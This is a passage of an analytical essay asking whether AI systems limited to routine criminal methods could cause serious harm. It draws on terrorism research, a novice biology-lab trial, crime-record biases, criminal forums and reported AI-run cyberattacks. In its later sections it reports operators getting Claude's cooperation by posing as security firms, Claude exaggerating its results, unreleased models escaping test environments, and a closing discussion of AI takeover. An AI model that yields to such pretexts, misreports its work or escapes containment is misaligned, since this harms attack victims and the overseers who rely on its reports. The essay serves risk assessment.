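This evidence comes from one expert and a few manuals, and Kenney warns against treating it as conclusive. He also mentions two exceptions, the bombings in Casablanca in 2003 and in a Cairo bazaar in 2005, where the bombers reportedly used instructions from the internet. He says such devices do limited damage, which is hard to reconcile with his own figure of 45 deaths in Casablanca. The bombers may have practised beforehand, but the published accounts did not establish whether they had.

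A wrong recipe is also a different problem from a lack of tacit skill, because a better author could correct the recipe, while readers can gain the skill only through practice.

Kenney's informants disagreed about how hard terrorism is, largely because those who called it easy tended to talk about shootings, while those who called it difficult tended to talk about explosives. Both kinds of attack were common in the database he used, where about half of attacks between 1998 and 2004 involved explosives and more than 30% involved firearms.

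### Two plots in Britain

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed themselves and 52 other people on London's transport system. Two of the four had trained in Pakistan. The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), a shorter article by Kenney, adds that they had grown up in Britain and so knew how to move around and get what they needed without attracting police attention. Three of the bombers had travelled to London just over a week earlier and ridden the Underground, apparently as a rehearsal.

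Two years later, another group left two car bombs in central London, but neither exploded. According to the newspaper Dawn, the plotters turned to a suicide attack on Glasgow airport when their first plan failed. The explosives in the vehicle used there also failed, the news agency AP reported, and one of the plotters, Kafeel Ahmed, died.

Kenney contrasts the medical doctors behind the 2007 plot with the petty criminals who had killed so many people in 2005. Ahmed was actually an engineer, which sharpens the contrast because even his technical education did not make up for a lack of practice. Within a day of its first failure, the group improvised a new plan with a different target and method of attack, but its members lacked the skill to make it work.

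Two plots can't establish that training made the difference, because the groups differed in other ways. Kenney suggests only that attackers like those of 2007 could have got much of their technical information from open sources such as the internet. If hands-on experience is so important, plots that include someone who has fought abroad should be more successful. Some evidence suggests that they are across Western countries as a whole. But *How dangerous are Domestic Terror Plotters with Foreign Fighter Experience?* found that such plots in the United States were less likely to go ahead and, if they did, less likely to cause mass casualties. *Sometimes they come back* found the same with data for 1990 to 2017.

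The likely reason is that police watch people known to have fought abroad. Combat experience is also an imperfect measure of the relevant skill, since fighting in a foreign war teaches little about living undetected in a Western city.

Practising at home can attract attention too. According to the National Institute of Justice article, some trainers didn't let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb until the last day of a course, which kept the course secret but left the students with almost no practice. Members of a British group that plotted to bomb London in 2004 did test their devices, and one failed test revealed a problem that would otherwise have appeared during the attack. Suicide bombing makes experience harder to build up, because the people who gain the most of it die in the attack.

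### Novices in a laboratory

At least for a task that is safe to study, a randomised trial can show how many people would fail with the same instructions, which comparing a few plots cannot do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

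The participants, mostly undergraduates, had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher and no written procedure. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the safety filters that block dangerous requests.

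Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size expecting success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

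They then combined the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that help from a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but the estimated probability of some improvement was 85.5%.

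The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, yet it did no better on the core sequence. This can happen when one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose 90% of people get through each of five steps but only 10% get through a sixth. About 5.9% will finish. If a model halves the failures at the five easier steps, the figure rises only to 7.7%, a difference a trial of 153 people would probably miss.

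Tacit skill seems to explain only part of the low completion rates. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because they could watch somebody do the work. But participants did fairly well at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Of the participants without models, 55% succeeded, as did 69% of those with them. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

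Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, similarly concluded from the participants' chats that a lack of tacit skill was not the only barrier, because the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, said that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices were therefore in much the same position as the readers of Kenney's manuals, who could not recognise a bad recipe.

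Novices also seem to get less help from models than the models can provide. The Hindustan Times reports that on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with models scored 28%, but the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices used older models, which may explain part of the gap.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most beginners to do this work in eight weeks, but it is weaker evidence about later models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, though it is unclear whether better advice leads to better results at the bench. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data.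 These tasks test part of obstacle-handling, because correcting a failed experiment requires understanding it first, but the agents do not have to carry out the correction by hand.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a real offender. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or take a project from beginning to end.

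### What crime records leave out

Hong and colleagues knew about everyone who tried. If they had heard only about the nine people who completed the core sequence, they might have concluded that a novice with a search engine can do this work. People who study crime are often in that position because they miss many of the failed attempts.

Suppose 1,000 people follow the same instructions for a fraud. An unexpected difficulty stops 880 of them, who give up before anybody notices. The police hear about the other 120, and every file describes the same routine. Some of the 120 were lucky and never met the difficulty, while others met it and found a way around it. The files may not show which people did which, because small setbacks such as a frozen bank account are rarely recorded in them or in the court records behind many crime scripts.

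Databases of attacks have similar gaps. Kenney found that the one he used often did not record what type of explosive device the attackers had, or whether they bought or made it. The data could therefore show the same kind of attack whether a group bought a working device or spent a year learning to build one.

More thorough investigations tend to uncover more improvisation. The details about the September 11 plotters' failed language lessons and replacement pilots come largely from an official commission. Few crimes get one, so the lack of setbacks in the file on an ordinary bombing is weak evidence that there were none.

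Some records are biased in the opposite direction, because offenders who make mistakes are easier to catch. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, Mohammad Salameh went back to a car rental agency several times to claim a $400 refund on the van his group had blown up. This led investigators to his accomplices. Cases like his help explain why Kenney found militants so careless. More careful militants may have left him less to study, although he also found basic errors in the most destructive attacks.

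So records of completed crimes probably make routine methods look easier than they are, while records of arrests make offenders look clumsier than they are. Neither shows how often people who follow a routine rigidly fail, which is the most important figure for premise 2.

### The arithmetic of obstacles

A high failure rate matters less to an offender who can try many targets than to one who needs a particular target. Suppose a method has 20 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of going as planned. A completely rigid offender, who gives up at the first obstacle, will complete about 12% of his attempts (0.9^20). He can expect about 122 successes against 1,000 independent targets, but he will probably fail if he needs one in particular.

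An offender who can solve half the obstacles he meets gets through each step 95% of the time. He completes all 20 steps in about 36% of his attempts (0.95^20), three times as often as the rigid offender.

The consequences of failure also matter. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that one failed attempt in 20 leads to the offender's arrest and that successful attempts never do.

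| Share of obstacles he can solve | Chance of success at one target | Expected successes against 1,000 targets | Expected successes before arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 122 | 3 |
| Half | 36% | 358 | 11 |
| Nine in ten | 82% | 818 | 90 |

Solving half the obstacles triples what an offender achieves against a fixed number of targets, but it quadruples what he achieves before arrest, because he succeeds more often and has fewer failures that could get him caught. The risk of arrest may hardly matter to someone who sends fraudulent emails from a country that ignores complaints, but a bomber may get very few attempts. The group behind the 2007 car bombs could make no more attempts after its second failure, at Glasgow airport.

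The rigid offender would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. His chance is lower if all five are against the same target, because a lock that stopped him once will probably stop him again, and the owner may be on guard by then.

The results of a mass attack are much less predictable when all the targets share the same obstacles. Suppose the method has a 12% chance of working on all 1,000 targets and an 88% chance of working on none. The average is still about 120 successes, but the most likely result is zero. Defenders can produce that result by blocking a step that every attempt relies on, as Marcus Hutchins did to WannaCry by registering one web address. An offender who can't adapt has then lost all 1,000 targets, whereas one who can find a way past that step could start again with most of them.

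These figures illustrate the logic and are not estimates for any real crime. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an offender who can overcome half the obstacles may overcome only the easier half. If one of the remaining obstacles stops nearly everybody, as assembling DNA seems to have done in the laboratory trial, his completion rate will hardly improve.

### Which harms tolerate rigidity

Rigid methods work best when there are many interchangeable targets and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Mass phishing, false invoices and automated attacks on unpatched computers all fit. So do the early stages of romance fraud, in which workers can drop anyone who expresses doubts. Premise 2 holds up well for these crimes, though they are vulnerable to a defence that protects every target at once.

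Premise 2 is much weaker when the offender needs a particular target, such as the files of one well-defended ministry, or when the work takes practised skill and one mistake can ruin it, as with making a reliable bomb or a dangerous virus. Insurgents in a long war against a capable army also have to adapt their methods, because the army keeps finding ways to block what worked before. Burglary and car theft are in between. Thieves have plenty of targets, but each failure carries some risk, and research on displacement suggests that many give up when a prevention scheme gets in their way.

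The severity of a harm is a poor guide to how much flexibility it requires. Vehicle attacks have killed many people and take little more than the ability to drive. Rigid methods can also cause very costly damage by chance. Suppose that ten of 10,000 companies are as important to their industries as Change Healthcare was to American health care, and are no better defended than the rest. An offender who tries the same method on all 10,000 and succeeds 12% of the time has a more than 70% chance of getting into at least one of the ten, though he can't count on getting into any particular one.

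## What the human record implies for AI systems

Premise 3 is that an AI system with the same repertoire could carry out these routine methods. Testing it requires evidence about what criminals have managed to do with AI, how AI agents have fared in real attacks, and how they perform in tests.

### AI on the criminal forums

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that generative AI was changing the underground trade. They searched their collection of 100 million posts and messages for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing a program by describing it to a chatbot). They kept threads started since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads up to December 2025. Software grouped these by topic, and two researchers closely analysed about 3,200. They later analysed 575 threads from another sample that ran to July 2026.

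A language model also picked out relevant threads. It found long, detailed discussions of AI-written code, but these were a small part of what forum users did with AI, so reading only that selection would have given the wrong impression of how they used it.

Forum users put AI to practical use mostly in fraud and other schemes that make a little money from each of many attempts. They generated blog posts to attract advertising revenue, ran social media bots, and produced text and pictures for fake online relationships. Experienced programmers used chatbots to save time on ordinary code, as they might in a day job. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability.

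Beginners got little out of AI coding tools because they often didn't know what to ask for and couldn't tell why a program had failed. When one user explained how he had got a chatbot to help disguise malware, another replied that malware like that would make a security analyst's job very easy. Ready-made scripts cost little or nothing and have usually worked for somebody else already, though sellers tend to give them away only once they have become less effective.

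Sellers also advertised chatbots made for crime. The apparent developers of one complained about its fearsome reputation in the media and admitted that it was essentially ChatGPT without the restrictions. Many newcomers wanted to learn from other people anyway, because belonging to a community was part of what attracted them.

Forum users began using Claude for coding on a large scale in January 2026, though mostly for general programming. Only people who already had the skills got good results. Some used AI agents for dull administrative work and for running bots. Automating this work could matter because boredom drives some administrators out of the trade.

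Anyone can join these forums, so the study provides little evidence about closed groups, and people with a profitable method have a reason to keep it quiet. The researchers reply that a really useful technique would normally have produced a market in guides and services, and they found little sign of one up to the end of 2025. In 2026, however, they saw more people requesting and advertising AI-related services, which weakens their argument.

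### Two conclusions from the same fact

The researchers' main advice to policymakers is not to panic. Most cybercriminals already rely on ready-made material and need little technical skill, so a tool that makes programming easier doesn't change much for them. In the argument from precedent, the same fact is a reason to think that an AI system would need little ability to handle new situations in order to do harm.

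These conclusions can both be true because they answer different questions. Hughes and colleagues ask how much AI adds to the harm that people already do, while the argument from precedent concerns the minimum capability an AI system needs to cause harm.

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each use a bought script to steal $10,000 a year, or $10 million in all. If each of them gets a chatbot that can write an equally good script, the total stays at $10 million. But if an AI agent can run the bought script by itself, it adds another $10,000 a year to the total without inventing anything.

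The first claim would stop being true if there were many such agents. Ten thousand of them could in principle steal another $100 million, although they would compete for the same victims and would probably take less. AI would then have transformed the trade even though every agent used an old method. The reassuring conclusion therefore holds only if people still have to run the crimes.

Hughes and colleagues imagine a future in which one person could buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and leave it running. They call this the "Stand-Alone Complex", after a science-fiction series. In their milder scenario, "vibercrime", AI helps with coding and administration but cybercrime keeps its structure. By mid-2026 they had seen traces of both scenarios, but no major disruption of hacking.

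### Attacks that AI agents largely ran

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

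Human operators chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the system behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools that security testers use, and wrote its own code mainly to connect those tools to Claude. This is close to premise 3, in which an AI system uses a known repertoire. But Claude also had to write attack code tailored to the flaws it found and work out which stolen passwords opened which systems. The campaign therefore required some adapting and working around obstacles, and Claude did much of this.

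Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or treating public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Even with a familiar method, an offender can't fix a failed step without realising it has failed.

Several security researchers criticised the report. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it a "marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that help defenders recognise an attacker. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports the same complaint, and says Yann LeCun told an American senator he was being "played" by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. TechRadar's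 *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of a security company, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

The missing evidence is a weakness, because outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure and Anthropic may benefit if its model looks powerful. But part of the criticism supports the argument from precedent. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, Beaumont also said that the attackers were not inventing anything new. If they still got into major technology companies and government agencies, they didn't need new methods. The same article says researchers had found that AI agents could not yet complete many-step tasks without human input, but that claim has since become harder to defend.

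A single campaign may be unusual, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It is a fuller analysis of the activity that Anthropic described to Verizon. About two thirds of the users got help with writing malware. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, where an attacker is especially likely to meet something unexpected. The others may not have used it for this because Claude was bad at it, because its safeguards interfered, or because they never got that far.

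Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. They saw more users asking for help with live operations, including some with little or moderate skill. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and their score measures how worrying a user's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect" (quoted in CGTN, 2026), but warned that rapid progress might make this obsolete. Accounts also differ on the scope of the supporting finding that uncommon techniques were rare. TechTarget applies it to all AI-assisted actions, while theCUBE Research connects it with malware development. If it covers only malware, we can learn little from it about what attackers do with AI once they are inside a network.

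### The cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical, but they give some idea of what the more ambitious attackers could do.

Some of the attacks were routine. A Russian-speaking extortionist found one method that worked against AI companies, then repeated it with slight changes against about thirty of them in about four days. Other criminals, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group, often did not understand the networks they were robbing. They gave the AI little more than a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to examine the system, write programs and keep trying when it met obstacles.

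Other attackers used AI to produce something new. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild the malware until they didn't. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lone political activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and broke into at least four sites with it.

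An attacker can find a new flaw without inventing a new method, and the Chinese-speaking group's agents searched for flaws by repeating a set procedure. But these cases involved more than running a bought tool, and they are a reason not to assume that AI systems can only copy.

They also seem to conflict with the forum study, which found no credible reports of AI discovering vulnerabilities, probably because the two sources cover different people. Spies and serious extortionists have little reason to discuss their work on an open forum, while Anthropic can see what they ask Claude to do. But Anthropic sees only its own users, and outsiders have to take much of its account on trust.

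Some incidents were not the work of criminals. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a few unreleased models escaped their test environments, and in the Hugging Face case AI agents reached a real company's systems.

### A premise that is losing ground

How badly AI systems handle unfamiliar situations changes over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It built the simulation because most hacking exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires dozens of steps across several computers and can take human experts days or weeks.

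In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten.

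The rise from three to six could be luck, since there were only ten attempts each time. The longer trend is clearer. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

Small gains in reliability make a big difference over 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a system would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete the whole attack 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to complete it 60% of the time. Cutting the failure rate at each step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

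Progress on software tasks has been similarly fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit research group, that the length of software-engineering tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would increase about sevenfold in a year.

These results don't show that the models can handle anything unfamiliar. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The models also had explicit instructions and probably learned a lot about hacking from their training data, so a network of this kind may be new to them only in its details. AISI cautioned against treating any one benchmark as a precise measure of capability, and *Computing* reports that Mythos Preview did better when it had more computing power.

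Still, AI agents were less likely to stall in long attacks in May 2026 than a year earlier, so sceptics had less reason to rely on that weakness, and developers have released newer models since. If the trend continues, the argument from precedent will matter less for the most capable systems, because their weakness at handling novelty will no longer be a good reason for reassurance. It will still matter for cheaper and less capable systems, which more people can afford to run in large numbers.

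### Where AI differs from human offenders

Every human offender had some general ability to adapt when needed. Someone who buys a phishing kit may seldom use that ability, but that does not tell us how he would manage without it. An ability can be essential even if it is rarely used, like a car's ability to stop in an emergency.

Worms could not handle unexpected obstacles, but their programmers could plan for unusually uniform targets. In the 2025 spying campaign, the human operators helped handle obstacles by checking Claude's claims. An AI system working alone would have to notice its own failures, so premise 3 requires at least that ability, even for a method that rarely goes wrong.

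AI systems can make many more attempts than human attackers, who get tired or arrested. Somebody can restart an AI agent or run a thousand copies of it. At its busiest, the 2025 campaign made several requests per second. With enough separate targets, even a system that usually fails can succeed many times.

The extra attempts need computing power and accounts, which cost money, though some attackers avoid paying. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole companies' access to AI services and used it for further attacks. The political activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen access.

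More attempts also bring diminishing returns. The people in the forum study who filled websites with AI-written text complained that their revenue was falling. Romance fraudsters said that potential victims had become more suspicious or had turned to chatbots for company. If fraudsters make ten times as many attempts but each is a quarter as likely to succeed, they get two and a half times as many victims.

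Copies of an AI model may also fail in the same way, because they may share a blind spot. Human thieves have different habits and experience, so a lock that stops one may not stop the next. But copies don't always fail together. Mythos Preview, for example, got through the same simulated network on some attempts and not on others.

Running more copies of an AI system against the same target helps only to the extent that chance decides whether an attack succeeds. Real defenders may also change the network after they notice the first attempt.

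People who use the same company's model also depend on that company. Hughes and colleagues found that safety restrictions had some effect on forum users, who complained after 2024 that tricks for getting around the restrictions seldom worked for more than a week. Criminals can download a model and run it outside the company's control, but forum users found such models slower and less capable.

Attackers who make many attempts give defenders more to notice. Anthropic eventually detected the 2025 campaign because of its sustained activity. Defenders have long searched for the text and code that criminals reuse, but AI makes this harder by producing a different version each time. The Russian group's self-rebuilding malware is an extreme example.

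Defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using them to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems. Whether defenders gain as much as attackers will depend partly on whether they fix the problems they find, and the record of slow patching suggests that many won't do so quickly.

### How far the precedent goes, harm by harm

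The human precedent is strongest for mass fraud. Fraudsters have taken enormous sums by using scripts and standard tricks and dropping difficult targets. The romance-fraud experiment suggests that a language model can carry on much of the conversation. One forum user warned that AI-run personas were easy to spot when asked a complicated question, but a fraudster with enough targets can do without the people who ask one.

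An AI system would still need the other things fraudsters use, such as bank accounts, identity documents and people to move the money. For simpler frauds, such as ghost invoices, these requirements seem a bigger obstacle than a lack of ingenuity. In a long fraud, the system might also need help with the final stage, when experienced staff take over.

The precedent is nearly as strong for attackers willing to break into any weakly defended organisation. Hackers have done this for years with old exploits and stolen passwords, moving on when a target resists. There is also direct evidence that AI can do much of the work. After one of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals broke into a software provider, the operation collected login credentials covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of it. Premise 3 has the most support here, although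 people still chose the goals and handled the proceeds.

State-linked groups have often broken into individual well-defended organisations using deceptive emails and known vulnerabilities, so the human record suggests that attackers do not usually need to invent new methods for such targets. But skilled people carried out those attacks, and the record does not show that someone without their ability to get past obstacles could have done the same.

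The evidence on AI is mixed too. The spies of 2025 got into only a handful of about thirty chosen targets. The extortionist who attacked thirty AI companies also had a specific goal, access to an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen approaches, and Anthropic says they all failed. Mythos Preview's results in AISI's simulations suggest that newer models would do better, but those simulations had no defenders responding to the attacks.

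The human record mostly suggests that a weak AI system would not be enough for a long campaign against defenders who keep adapting. The IRA had to keep changing its bombs as the army learned to block them, and the Islamic State had to find ways around new roadblocks. Shining Path did enormous harm with conservative methods, but its success depended partly on how the state responded. An AI system that could not adapt would need people or other systems to adapt for it.

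AI agents can already do some of this work. The Russian group's agents adapted its malware repeatedly, but they had a narrow task and a clear test of success, namely whether a security product still recognised the program. People had designed the process and revised it when needed. An army can respond to insurgents in ways that no such test would detect, such as by winning over their supporters or cutting off their supplies.

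These offenders set no precedent for an AI system that permanently takes control away from humanity. Hackers and fraudsters depend on a working society, since stolen money is worth little without banks and shops. Insurgents may want to overthrow a government, but they are people who want to rule other people, and they need human recruits and supporters.

Most of these offenders also did not need their success to last. A ransomware gang has succeeded once the victim pays, even if the police close it down a month later. An AI system that took control would have to keep it against everyone who tried to take it back. If it had an independent 99% chance of surviving each month, it would have only about a 30% chance of lasting ten years. But its chances would improve if early victories left its opponents too weak to resist.

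Such a takeover may be possible even though it has no precedent, and it may not require a system to invent anything. Some of the steps might well be routine, such as stealing money or breaking into poorly defended computers, and the human record is informative about those. But we can't learn from it whether a series of such crimes could add up to lasting control, because none of these offenders achieved anything like it.
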